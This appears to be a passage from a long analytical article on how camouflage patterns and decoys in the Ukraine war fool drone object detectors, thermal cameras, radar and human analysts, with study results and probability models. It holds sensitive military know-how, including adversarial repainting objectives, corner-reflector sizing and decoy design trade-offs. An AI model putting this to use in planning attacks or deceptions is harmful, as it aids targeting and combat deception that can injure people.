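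Pro-Russian bloggers named the system that the truck stripes were meant to deceive, so the intent is clearer here than in the other cases. One wrote that the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply traffic, during the last part of its flight. Another doubted that breaking up a truck's silhouette would affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026).

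Newdick thinks the stripes are more likely meant to work earlier, while the drone is still searching for targets. This makes more technical sense, because a tracker that has locked on follows a small patch of the image, and bold stripes make that patch easier to find in the next frame. Stripes might therefore help a drone in its final approach, though nobody has reported testing this.

If the software misses a truck during the search, the truck could escape attack even when a person makes the final decision. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that the Hornet's operator selects an object that software may already have flagged, and that one operator could oversee several drones at once. Someone watching several screens may never look closely at a truck that the software hasn't marked. But if the operator does look, the stripes make the truck far more conspicuous than plain green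 paint would. Newdick therefore considers the stripes useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching the video.

Stripes offer very little protection if a drone detects targets mostly with a thermal camera, because they don't change the heat coming from the engine. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said in an article republished by Modern Ghana that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said how well the stripes work would depend on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint also reduces heat. This problem applies less to tyres, which are thick enough to cover warm metal.

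The effect of the stripes also depends on range. The reports don't give their width, but if they are 20 centimetres wide, each would be nearly two pixels wide on the example camera at 300 metres. At 1 km, dark and white would merge, and the truck would look like a plain vehicle in a paler colour. That might still help, because Ukrainian drones search for targets on roads that civilians also use, and a pale truck looks less military than a dark green one.

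No one has published a count of how many striped and plain trucks the drones found or hit.

### What unfamiliar paint does to a detector

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that in Ukraine, forest-green paint and the "Z" that marks Russian vehicles would be obvious cues for a detection algorithm to learn. If its training images include no stripes, he said, adding them to a vehicle would "certainly have an effect" on its performance.

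Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles out of distribution, meaning they no longer resemble the images the classifier was trained on. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness "brittleness", meaning that a model often relies on a few very specific features. De Cubber and Humphreys both reasoned from how detectors work in general, and neither cited a test on a striped truck.

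Knowing that an image is out of distribution isn't enough to predict how a network will score it. Training pushes a network towards correct scores on images like those it was trained on but doesn't control its scores on very different ones, so an unfamiliar surface may lower a truck's score, raise it or leave it unchanged. The printed turtle's odd surface raised its score as a rifle, and ordinary camouflage made Dimitriu and colleagues' simulated truck easier for most detectors to find.

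The closest thing to the stripes that researchers have tested is a random pattern on a simulated vehicle. In Suryanto and colleagues' test, such a pattern greatly impaired one detector but had little effect on another. The stripes could therefore protect the trucks against one model and be nearly useless against another. Painting the wheels was probably sensible, since Shuvo and Hossain found that wheels were among the features that most influenced YOLOv5.

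De Cubber pointed out that armies don't want their detectors to be too flexible and that developers who train a model on military buses wouldn't want it to generalise to school buses. A model with narrow categories is less likely to classify civilians as targets, but more likely to miss a real target with an unusual coat of paint.

An unfamiliar appearance usually hurts a decoy, however, because a decoy has to look enough like the training images to get a target's score. The roadside mannequins may have this problem, since a detector can mistake them for a fire team only if someone has trained it to recognize one.

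### How a new trick becomes training data

Retraining starts when someone notices that the detector is making errors. People then collect and label images of the new object. Developers mix these with the old images, because a network trained only on new images tends to get worse at recognizing what it was trained on earlier. They train the detector further, check that it still finds ordinary targets and load the new version onto the drones.

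Much depends on the label. The table shows the main choices for a striped truck and for a decoy.

| New images | Label | What the network learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks | Truck | To recognise trucks despite stripes | More false alarms on other vehicles |
| Striped trucks | A category of their own | To look for the stripes | False alarms on similar patterns |
| Decoys | Nothing there | To give the decoy a low score | Missing real targets that look alike |
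| Decoys | Decoy | To tell the decoy from the real thing | Treating a new design as real |

Giving known fakes their own category has practical advantages. If a dummy tank is labeled "nothing there", the network may learn to give less weight to the features that real tanks share with it. With a "decoy" category, the network can still use those features to find both, and it only has to learn what separates them. The operator also sees a box marked "decoy" and can check it.

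Stripes could make trucks easier to target if a recognition model learned striped trucks as a separate category. Newdick suggests that an attacker could train a drone to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. The drone could then tell military trucks from civilian ones on a shared road, which is otherwise one of the attacker's harder problems. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on stripes might also flag a logo on a civilian van or something printed on a building.

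Mislabelled training data can make decoys more effective. If an army hits a dummy tank, mistakes it for a real one and adds the footage to its training set with that label, the next version of the detector will be more likely to classify dummies of the same type as tanks.

### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. He told RFE/RL that developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint again. The swirling pattern may already be such a change, since it appeared after the zebra stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology cluster, said that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but wouldn't give details.

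The length of the cycle can be written roughly as

*T* = *N*/*r* + *t*

where *N* is the number of usable images that retraining requires, *r* is the number that drones collect each week, and *t* is the time needed to label them, train the model and distribute it. Take the Avengers platform's rate of 12,000 targets a week. If one in a hundred were a striped truck, and each sighting gave one usefully different image, collecting 2,000 images would take about 17 weeks. If one in ten were striped, it would take less than two. A pattern on a few trucks could therefore last for months, while one that spread to much of the fleet would soon supply the examples needed to defeat it.

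Developers can shorten the wait by generating training images on a computer, and Newdick notes that they can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment. Detectors trained this way may do worse on real photographs, as Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' did. A developer could also generate trucks in thousands of random patterns, so that the network relies less on paint of any pattern. Geirhos and colleagues achieved a similar effect in a classifier by training it on repainted pictures. If this worked for trucks, changing from zebra stripes to swirls would help Russia very little.

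The remaining delay, *t*, depends largely on the organisation. Moore complained in 2024 of models that developers updated perhaps twice a year. If it took six months to adjust to tyres, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. Central Command was about to test whether five groups of its own staff could use five companies' products without an engineer's help. Such tools would shorten labelling and training but wouldn't supply more pictures of a rare truck.

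Repainting also takes time, because every truck has to be painted again, whereas an army can update its detector by copying a file to every drone. If a pattern fools the detector for 30 days and the Russians repaint every 90, the paint protects their trucks for a third of the time. They could avoid repainting by giving each truck a different pattern, as long as the detector hasn't learned to ignore paint altogether.

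Decoys have a similar grace period. In October 2026 Maurin called it the "window of first exposure", and added that a decoy won't necessarily succeed during it or be rejected afterwards. He thinks even a decoy that the enemy eventually rejects may use up an analyst's attention or the classifier's capacity. The claim about attention is more convincing, because a one-pass detector such as YOLO does the same amount of computation on every frame, whether or not it contains a decoy.

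Maurin, whose company develops decoys, calls these effects hypotheses. The deceptions he describes from experience fooled people. At Pokrovsk he pretended over the radio to be in a trench, and two minutes later a drone camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check. His main example of decoys used in large numbers is Russia's cheap unarmed drones, which carry reflectors to resemble armed ones on radar. That example doesn't show how an image detector would respond.

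Still, a cheap decoy may be worthwhile even if it works only briefly. A Hornet reportedly costs $6,000, probably more than a scrap car and a few dressed mannequins, so drawing a single strike could justify setting them up. It may also be harder to train a detector to reject these scenes than to reject the painted bombers, because the car, clothes and stretch of road vary and the scenes don't all share one distinguishing mark. The detector would have to use something they have in common, such as the gunners' lack of movement, which it can't detect if it examines one frame at a time.

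## One decoy facing detectors, human analysts, thermal cameras and radar

A decoy has to deceive every sensor or person the enemy relies on before firing. A mannequin that never moves may deceive software that examines one frame at a time, but a pilot who watches it for half a minute will probably become suspicious. A pattern tuned for a detector can look odd to a person, and a copy that looks right to a person may be as cold as the grass around it, which a thermal camera can reveal. An inflatable without added metal reflects very little radar. Turner Shaw, writing in Small Wars Journal (2026), argues that US ground units must assume they are always under observation by radio receivers, satellites and drones that loiter for hours.

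The order in which sensors, software and analysts examine a decoy matters. The U.S. Naval Institute article on hiding ships describes algorithms that watch satellite and drone feeds and alert a person when an object of interest appears, because analysts cannot search so much footage themselves. In that arrangement, the analyst never sees a decoy that fails to trigger the software. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) draws on US Army manuals about adversaries' tactics to describe an attack in which receivers locate a command post by its radio transmissions, a drone confirms what is there, and artillery fires. A dummy command post that transmits nothing might never attract the drone, even if its paint would deceive a detector.

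### How far a detector agrees with people

If detectors and people made the same mistakes, the same decoy could fool both. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025), a study from TNO, offers the most direct comparison. It examined whether a detector's confidence score could replace slow and costly trials with human observers. The detector was YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast network suited to cheap hardware. The target was a person in camouflage, so the study is about missed detections.

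The team pasted a man into photographs of a sandy, bushy landscape and of Amsterdam. His suits used colours from one scene or the other, either as a single average colour or as a fractal pattern, which has blotches of many sizes like natural scenery. Six people, including two of the study's authors and none with a military background, then looked at 64 of the pictures four times each. They pressed a key when they found the man, which gave a search time. Next they fixed their gaze far from him and moved it closer until they could recognise him out of the corner of an eye. The angle between their gaze and the man at that point measures how conspicuous he was.

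The team repeated both tasks with 14 frames from a film of a man in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest. The table gives the rank correlations between YOLO's score and the human results. A value of 1 means the pictures rank in the same order on both measures, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Search time should correlate negatively, since people find a plainly visible man sooner.

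| YOLO's score compared with | Pasted-in man | Filmed man |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | −0.65 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Conspicuity | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The detector's scores agree well with the human results on the artificial pictures and less well on the real film. Van der Burg and colleagues attribute the weak search result to the small number of trials and to the man being too easy to find. People needed only 500 to 750 milliseconds to find him in every frame, which left little variation for the detector's score to predict. Even the correlation of 0.58 for conspicuity means the two rankings share only about a third of their variance.

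YOLO's results differed most from the observers' for the fractal suit in bush colours, which had strong dark patches. YOLO had difficulty detecting the suit at close range, and in the urban scene its score rose as the man got farther away. The researchers think the patches made an arm or another body part seem missing, and that the network needed most of a body to be visible, while people can recognise a body from a part. Across all the pictures, fractal suits lowered YOLO's average score from 0.85 to 0.55. They reduced conspicuity to people from 6.3 to 5.4 degrees in the bush and from 7.3 to 6.8 degrees in the city, though the city difference could be due to chance. In the forest film, YOLO also failed to detect the man when he squatted.

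This suggests that a dummy with bold markings or deep shadows from a net might look fine to a pilot at 100 metres while the detector misses it, a failure that a decoy maker could easily overlook. More ordinary qualities seem to help with both detectors and people. Shading that brought out the man's limbs raised YOLO's score at close range, and contrast with the background made him easier for both the network and the observers to find.

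The study can't show whether an object that YOLO mistakes for a person would also deceive people, because every picture contained a real man. In the first trial, the team set the detection threshold at 0.0001, far lower than anyone would use in practice, and YOLO still didn't mistake any of the random clutter in the two scenes for a person. Its score for the man reached 0.8 when he was about 60 pixels tall in the bush and 40 in the city. On the example camera in the first section, a standing mannequin would be that tall at about 80 and 120 metres respectively.

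How closely a network agrees with people also depends on its type. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) tested how well people and networks recognise partly covered objects. People and most transformers did worse when the covering had camouflage colours, especially colours taken from the scene. Older CNNs tended to do worst when the covering was a neutral colour. Draping a camouflage net over a decoy to hide its faults from a pilot may therefore lower its recognition score only slightly on a small CNN but more on a transformer. Nobody has tested this with a real net and decoy.

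A Czech field experiment had suitable objects and observers for a test of decoys but measured concealment instead. In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* (2025), Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues set out six objects on a training range, including two dummy mortars, one made from a black plastic tube and the other from logs. They asked 23 military students to find the objects from 150 to 400 metres away with the naked eye, optical instruments, thermal sensors and a drone. They treated decoys as a kind of camouflage, so they counted a dummy that nobody noticed as a success. The decoys were 70 per cent effective on that measure, but the same result would be a failure for decoys meant to draw fire, which have to be noticed.

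The experiment did not include an automated detector. Its table breaks down false positives by instrument instead of by object, so it doesn't show how often students mistook the plastic tube for a mortar. The students wrote down what kind of target they thought they had found, so the original forms may show this.

### A surface for two audiences

As Tsybulia and Volokyta warned, adversarial patches tend to catch a person's eye. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tried to avoid this when hiding vehicles. Their program, developed with the US Army Research Laboratory, uses an image generator to repaint the whole vehicle in a photograph. It borrows colours and textures either from the vehicle's immediate surroundings or from something common in that type of scene, such as trees for a car in a car park.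 The program minimises a sum of penalties:

*L* = *L*(structure) + *αL*(style) + *βL* + *γL*(colour) + *λL*(detector)

The structure term preserves the vehicle's light and dark areas so it still looks solid. The style term penalises differences from the borrowed texture. The background term, used only when copying the immediate surroundings, helps the vehicle blend in. The detector term penalises successful detection. A larger *λ* puts more weight on deceiving the detector and less on looking natural.

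The colour term shows where the two aims conflict. Without it, the program shifted the vehicle's colours to deceive the detector while the style penalty hardly changed. An optimiser will use any change that the formula does not penalise, and no formula captures everything a person might notice.

The method still worked well with these restrictions. On aerial photographs at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 98 per cent to 18 per cent with colours taken from the surroundings, and to 28 per cent with colours typical of the scene. With two older patch methods, AP was 89 and 97 per cent. A natural appearance therefore doesn't have to make a pattern less effective, although the comparison favours the repaint because it covered the whole vehicle.

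The evidence about human observers is weaker. Fang and colleagues asked participants which of three methods best matched the reference texture. They chose the new method in 53 per cent of cases when the texture came from the surroundings and in 85 per cent when it came from the scene type. These results show which repaint participants preferred, but not whether anyone would have failed to notice the vehicle. A car covered in leaf texture could match the trees and still look out of place on tarmac. The physical test was also limited, as it used small 3D-printed models. Projecting the patterns onto them clearly lowered the detector's confidence.

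A decoy designer could adapt the formula by using a real tank's paint as the reference and rewarding a box labelled "tank". The style and detector terms would mostly favour the same changes, since the detector was trained on pictures of real tanks. They would conflict only once the copy was good and the program began adding markings that no real tank has.

Zhao and colleagues' false stop sign worked best close up, where the camera could record its detail, but a person can also see odd markings best there. At 1 km, fine-tuning the markings does little either to fool a detector or to alert a person.

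### Heat, radar and radio

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which depends mainly on how warm a surface is. According to CSIS, the thermal camera on the Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone used in Ukraine, lets an operator judge whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. A perfect visual copy with a cold engine would look abandoned. That makes it a less urgent target but doesn't prove it is a fake, because a real tank also cools after a long stop.

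Thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, which limits how accurate the heat has to be. The Czech team's thermal scope has an image 384 pixels wide, with sensor elements 12 micrometres across behind a 25-millimetre lens. Each pixel covers a width of

*d* × 0.012 / 25

at distance *d*, which is 14 centimetres at 300 metres and 48 centimetres at 1 km. Inflatech's stated thermal detail of 0.6 metres would be little more than one pixel wide at the longer range. A few warm patches in the right places may therefore be enough.

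The power needed to keep a surface warmer than the air is roughly *hA*Δ*T*, where *A* is the warm area, Δ*T* is the temperature difference, and *h* is the rate of heat loss, about 15 watts per square metre per degree in a light wind. Keeping 4 square metres of engine deck 10 degrees above the air takes about 600 watts, or the heat from 1.6 litres of petrol a day. Warming all 80 square metres of a dummy tank by the same amount would take more than 30 litres a day. Dolan suggests heating a dummy generator at a decoy command post more cheaply, by piping in exhaust from the vehicle that towed it there and letting the gas escape through an imitation exhaust port. A camouflage net over the vehicle and generator hides the tubing.

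A decoy's paint can interfere with its thermal image. Dark patches absorb more sunlight than pale ones, and thin fabric warms and cools within minutes, while thick steel takes hours. A high-contrast pattern tuned for a daylight detector could therefore appear on a thermal camera as warm and cool blotches that a steel vehicle wouldn't have. After sunset, the decoy may go cold while a real tank beside it is still warm. The teams that tuned patterns for whole vehicles tested them on colour images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

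Decoys need quite different features to deceive radar. Maurin gives the example of unarmed Russian drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, which carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that sends radar waves back towards their source. Their paint makes no difference to the radar. The drones cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more.

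On the ground, a simple metal corner can do a similar job. For a reflector made of three triangular plates at right angles, the largest radar cross-section, a measure of how big an object looks to a radar, is

*σ* = 4π*a*⁴ / 3*λ*²

where *a* is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and *λ* is now the radar's wavelength. With 30-centimetre edges and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, *σ* is about 38 square metres. Making the edges half as long again multiplies it by five. The reflector can sit inside an inflatable, because radar passes through the fabric and a camera doesn't see through it. Radar therefore conflicts with visual tuning much less than heat does. A radar that forms images is harder to deceive, since one reflector gives a single bright point and a real vehicle gives several, spread over its length.

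A US Army exercise in Germany in early 2025 combined radio and visual decoys. According to The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*, a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division put transmitters next to inflatable guns and hid its real guns elsewhere. The opposing force picked up the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm that guns were there, and fired at the decoys three times. The brigade's radars then located the artillery that had fired.

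This is better evidence than most, because the decoys passed two different checks and the brigade's commander knew what had happened. However, he didn't say how often the opposing force inspected a decoy and left it alone. The signals may also have made the visual check easier to pass. A scout told to expect guns at a certain spot has less reason to doubt a gun-shaped object there than a scout who comes across it by chance.

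Dolan, who trains intelligence staff at the US Army's National Training Center, thinks drones often have little time to check a target. In exercises there, the opposing force's drones stay over a suspected command post only long enough to confirm it. Dolan recommends equipping a dummy command post with tents, vehicles and broken antennas, and connecting its radios by cable to a crew several hundred metres away. The dummy post can also relay the real one's messages, so that the enemy intercepts genuine traffic from the wrong place.

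### What a longer look reveals

Someone who watches a position for hours can use evidence that a single frame doesn't contain. Kolesnikov's *Без права на ошибку* (August 2026), a state newspaper's account of Russian drone operators, begins with a screen showing several possible Ukrainian targets, only two of which the operator knows to be real. The others are heat sources, false transmitters and a plywood and tarpaulin dummy. According to the article, footpaths, heat from a generator, the glare of a tablet screen in night-vision optics and drones taking off reveal real positions. When these signs all point to one place, the unit attacks it.

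This claim comes from one side, in an article celebrating the unit's decorated commander, and has no figures to support it. The operators also can't count the decoys that deceived them, because they would have recorded those as real targets. But the signs are plausible, because they all come from people living and working at a position, and no surface pattern can reproduce them.

Software could also detect some of these signs. A footpath is visible in a single picture, and a detector could learn to associate it with occupied positions. A program that compares frames could detect a drone taking off, and one that keeps images from previous days could detect that nothing at a site has changed. People therefore have the advantage of a longer look only as long as the software examines each frame separately.

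According to the same article, the Russian unit uses known decoys as practice targets for new operators, usually with captured drones. A recruit who finds no soldiers to attack and is running out of battery hits a dummy instead. Strike counts can therefore overstate how many decoys deceived operators. Suppose operators see 100 decoys, recognise 60 as fakes and later hit a quarter of those for practice. If they also attack the 40 they believe are real, the makers will count 55 strikes, although only 40 decoys deceived anyone. The rough formula for strikes in the section on Ukrainian decoys does not account for practice strikes.

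Placement can deceive even an observer who identifies every object correctly. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2 December 2026) reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher at a Russian position. Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesman, said Russian troops often put real firing positions close to such dummies. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the weapon and may first find the dummy that the Russians left in view.

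Falin also described a damaged Russian tank disguised as the one that had just fired. The working tank was in a shelter nearby under much better camouflage. A detector that labelled the wreck "tank" would have been right, and retraining it would not have exposed the trick, because the deception was about which tank had fired. The Ukrainians discovered both deceptions, so these cases show how the method works but not how often it succeeds.

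In a Modern War Institute article, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US Army officers supporting Ukraine, report that Ukrainian Patriot air-defence crews also use activity to make their decoys convincing. A team stays near the dummy, moves the fake radar and launchers from time to time, and tends them after a strike as if they were real. The real units transmit as little as possible, which makes a silent wooden decoy less suspicious.

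### Is medium fidelity good enough?

Alexander and Burlison argue that Ukraine's decoys need only medium fidelity, which they define as looking real to a reconnaissance drone at altitude. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video. A decoy can succeed even if an analyst later spots a wooden missile in the strike footage, because the real unit has had time to fire or move. However, CSIS lists among its main findings that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. If that is generally true, medium-fidelity decoys will become less effective as software replaces human observers.

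The officers' main evidence is a comparison of Russian claims with Ukraine's supply of Patriots. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, yet Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. If each claim refers to a whole battery, at least some must be wrong. This suggests that decoys could have absorbed some strikes, but Russia may instead have missed its targets, counted a damaged launcher as a whole system or exaggerated. The comparison doesn't show how many strikes decoys absorbed, how realistic the decoys were or whether software examined them.

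CSIS has even less evidence for its finding. Its interview-based study includes no detection rate for decoys and no comparison with human observers. Elsewhere in the study, CSIS says that decoys confuse both algorithms and operators, and describes the AI then in use on the battlefield as limited to basic object recognition and tracking.

The finding could still be right in some cases. Software can measure differences in brightness too small for a tired operator to notice, and a detector retrained on labelled pictures of a decoy may learn to tell it from the real weapon. But software can't recover detail the camera never recorded. CSIS itself notes that many FPV drones still use low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and reliable, which supports the officers' case.

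Alexander and Burlison count a delay as a success, while CSIS judges success by whether the software gives the right answer. A decoy that holds a drone crew's attention for only ten minutes is still useful to a Patriot battery that needs ten minutes to leave. For that purpose, the argument for medium fidelity is more convincing, although it is supported by practice, not a test. The officers accept that some conflicts will require very accurate decoys.

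### When the enemy requires several checks

An invented example helps to show where a designer should spend the next hour or the next hundred dollars. Suppose a decoy deceives the detector with a probability of 0.8, a human analyst with 0.6 and a thermal check with 0.5. If the enemy fires only when all three accept the decoy, and the checks are independent, the chance of drawing fire is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

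Tuning the surface might raise the decoy's chance of deceiving the detector to 0.95, which would bring its chance of passing all three checks to 0.285. Even a surface that deceived the detector every time would only bring the total to 0.30, because the other two checks would still reject most of the decoys. If heaters instead raised the chance of passing the thermal check from 0.5 to 0.8, the total would be 0.384.

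Tuning can also do harm. If the pattern that achieves 0.95 against the detector looks so odd that the human analyst's acceptance rate drops to 0.3, the total falls to 0.14. With these numbers, the pattern is worth using only if the analyst's rate stays above about 0.51. Tuning helps more when the detector is the weak point. If the detector accepts a decoy only 20 per cent of the time, a pattern that doubles this rate also doubles the chance of drawing fire, provided it doesn't make the analyst less likely to accept the decoy.

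Real checks are rarely independent. A printed panel looks right to every observer from the front and flat to every observer from the side, so it tends to fool them at the same time. A decoy can also be more likely to fool a thermal camera when it is less likely to fool an analyst. At noon, the sun has warmed a dummy's fabric, but an analyst can see its faults clearly. At dusk, the faults are harder to see, but the fabric is cold. In the table, half of the drone's passes happen in each condition, and the checks are independent within each condition. The averages for each check are the same as before.

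| Condition | Detector | Analyst | Thermal check | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front view | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Side view | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Average of the two views | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Noon | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Dusk | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Average of noon and dusk | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

If testers ran each check separately, they would get the same three averages for both decoys and miss that one draws fire twice as often as the other. They should therefore record all the checks on the same pass. The enemy's procedure can also link the checks, as when a drone pilot learns from a radio intercept what to expect.

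Some systems need only one alert. Dolan suggests that an enemy whose drones and scouts can't get through to a decoy may fire without confirming it, because the strong defences make the target seem real. If any one of the three checks is enough, the decoy fails to draw fire only when all of them reject it, so the chance of a strike is

1 − (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.96

The next table compares four versions of the decoy under different rules, again with independent checks.

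| Version | All three must accept | Any two | Any one | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Tuned, still looks natural | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Plain copy with better heat | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Tuned, looks odd | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

When one alert is enough for the enemy to act, a cheap, plain copy does almost as well as any other decoy. When the enemy wants two or three checks to agree, a more realistic heat signature is the best investment. The odd-looking pattern is clearly worth having only if the software decides alone, as Beskrestnov says it does on some Russian drones under jamming.

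A decoy may meet more than one of these rules in the same week. Suppose the detector decides alone in a share *f* of encounters and all three checks must agree in the rest. The odd-looking pattern then beats the plain copy when

0.95*f* + 0.14(1 − *f*) > 0.80*f* + 0.24(1 − *f*)

which requires *f* to be above roughly 0.4. On most accounts from Ukraine, people still choose the large majority of targets. With these invented figures, a designer who had to pick one surface today would leave the paint as it is and buy a heater.
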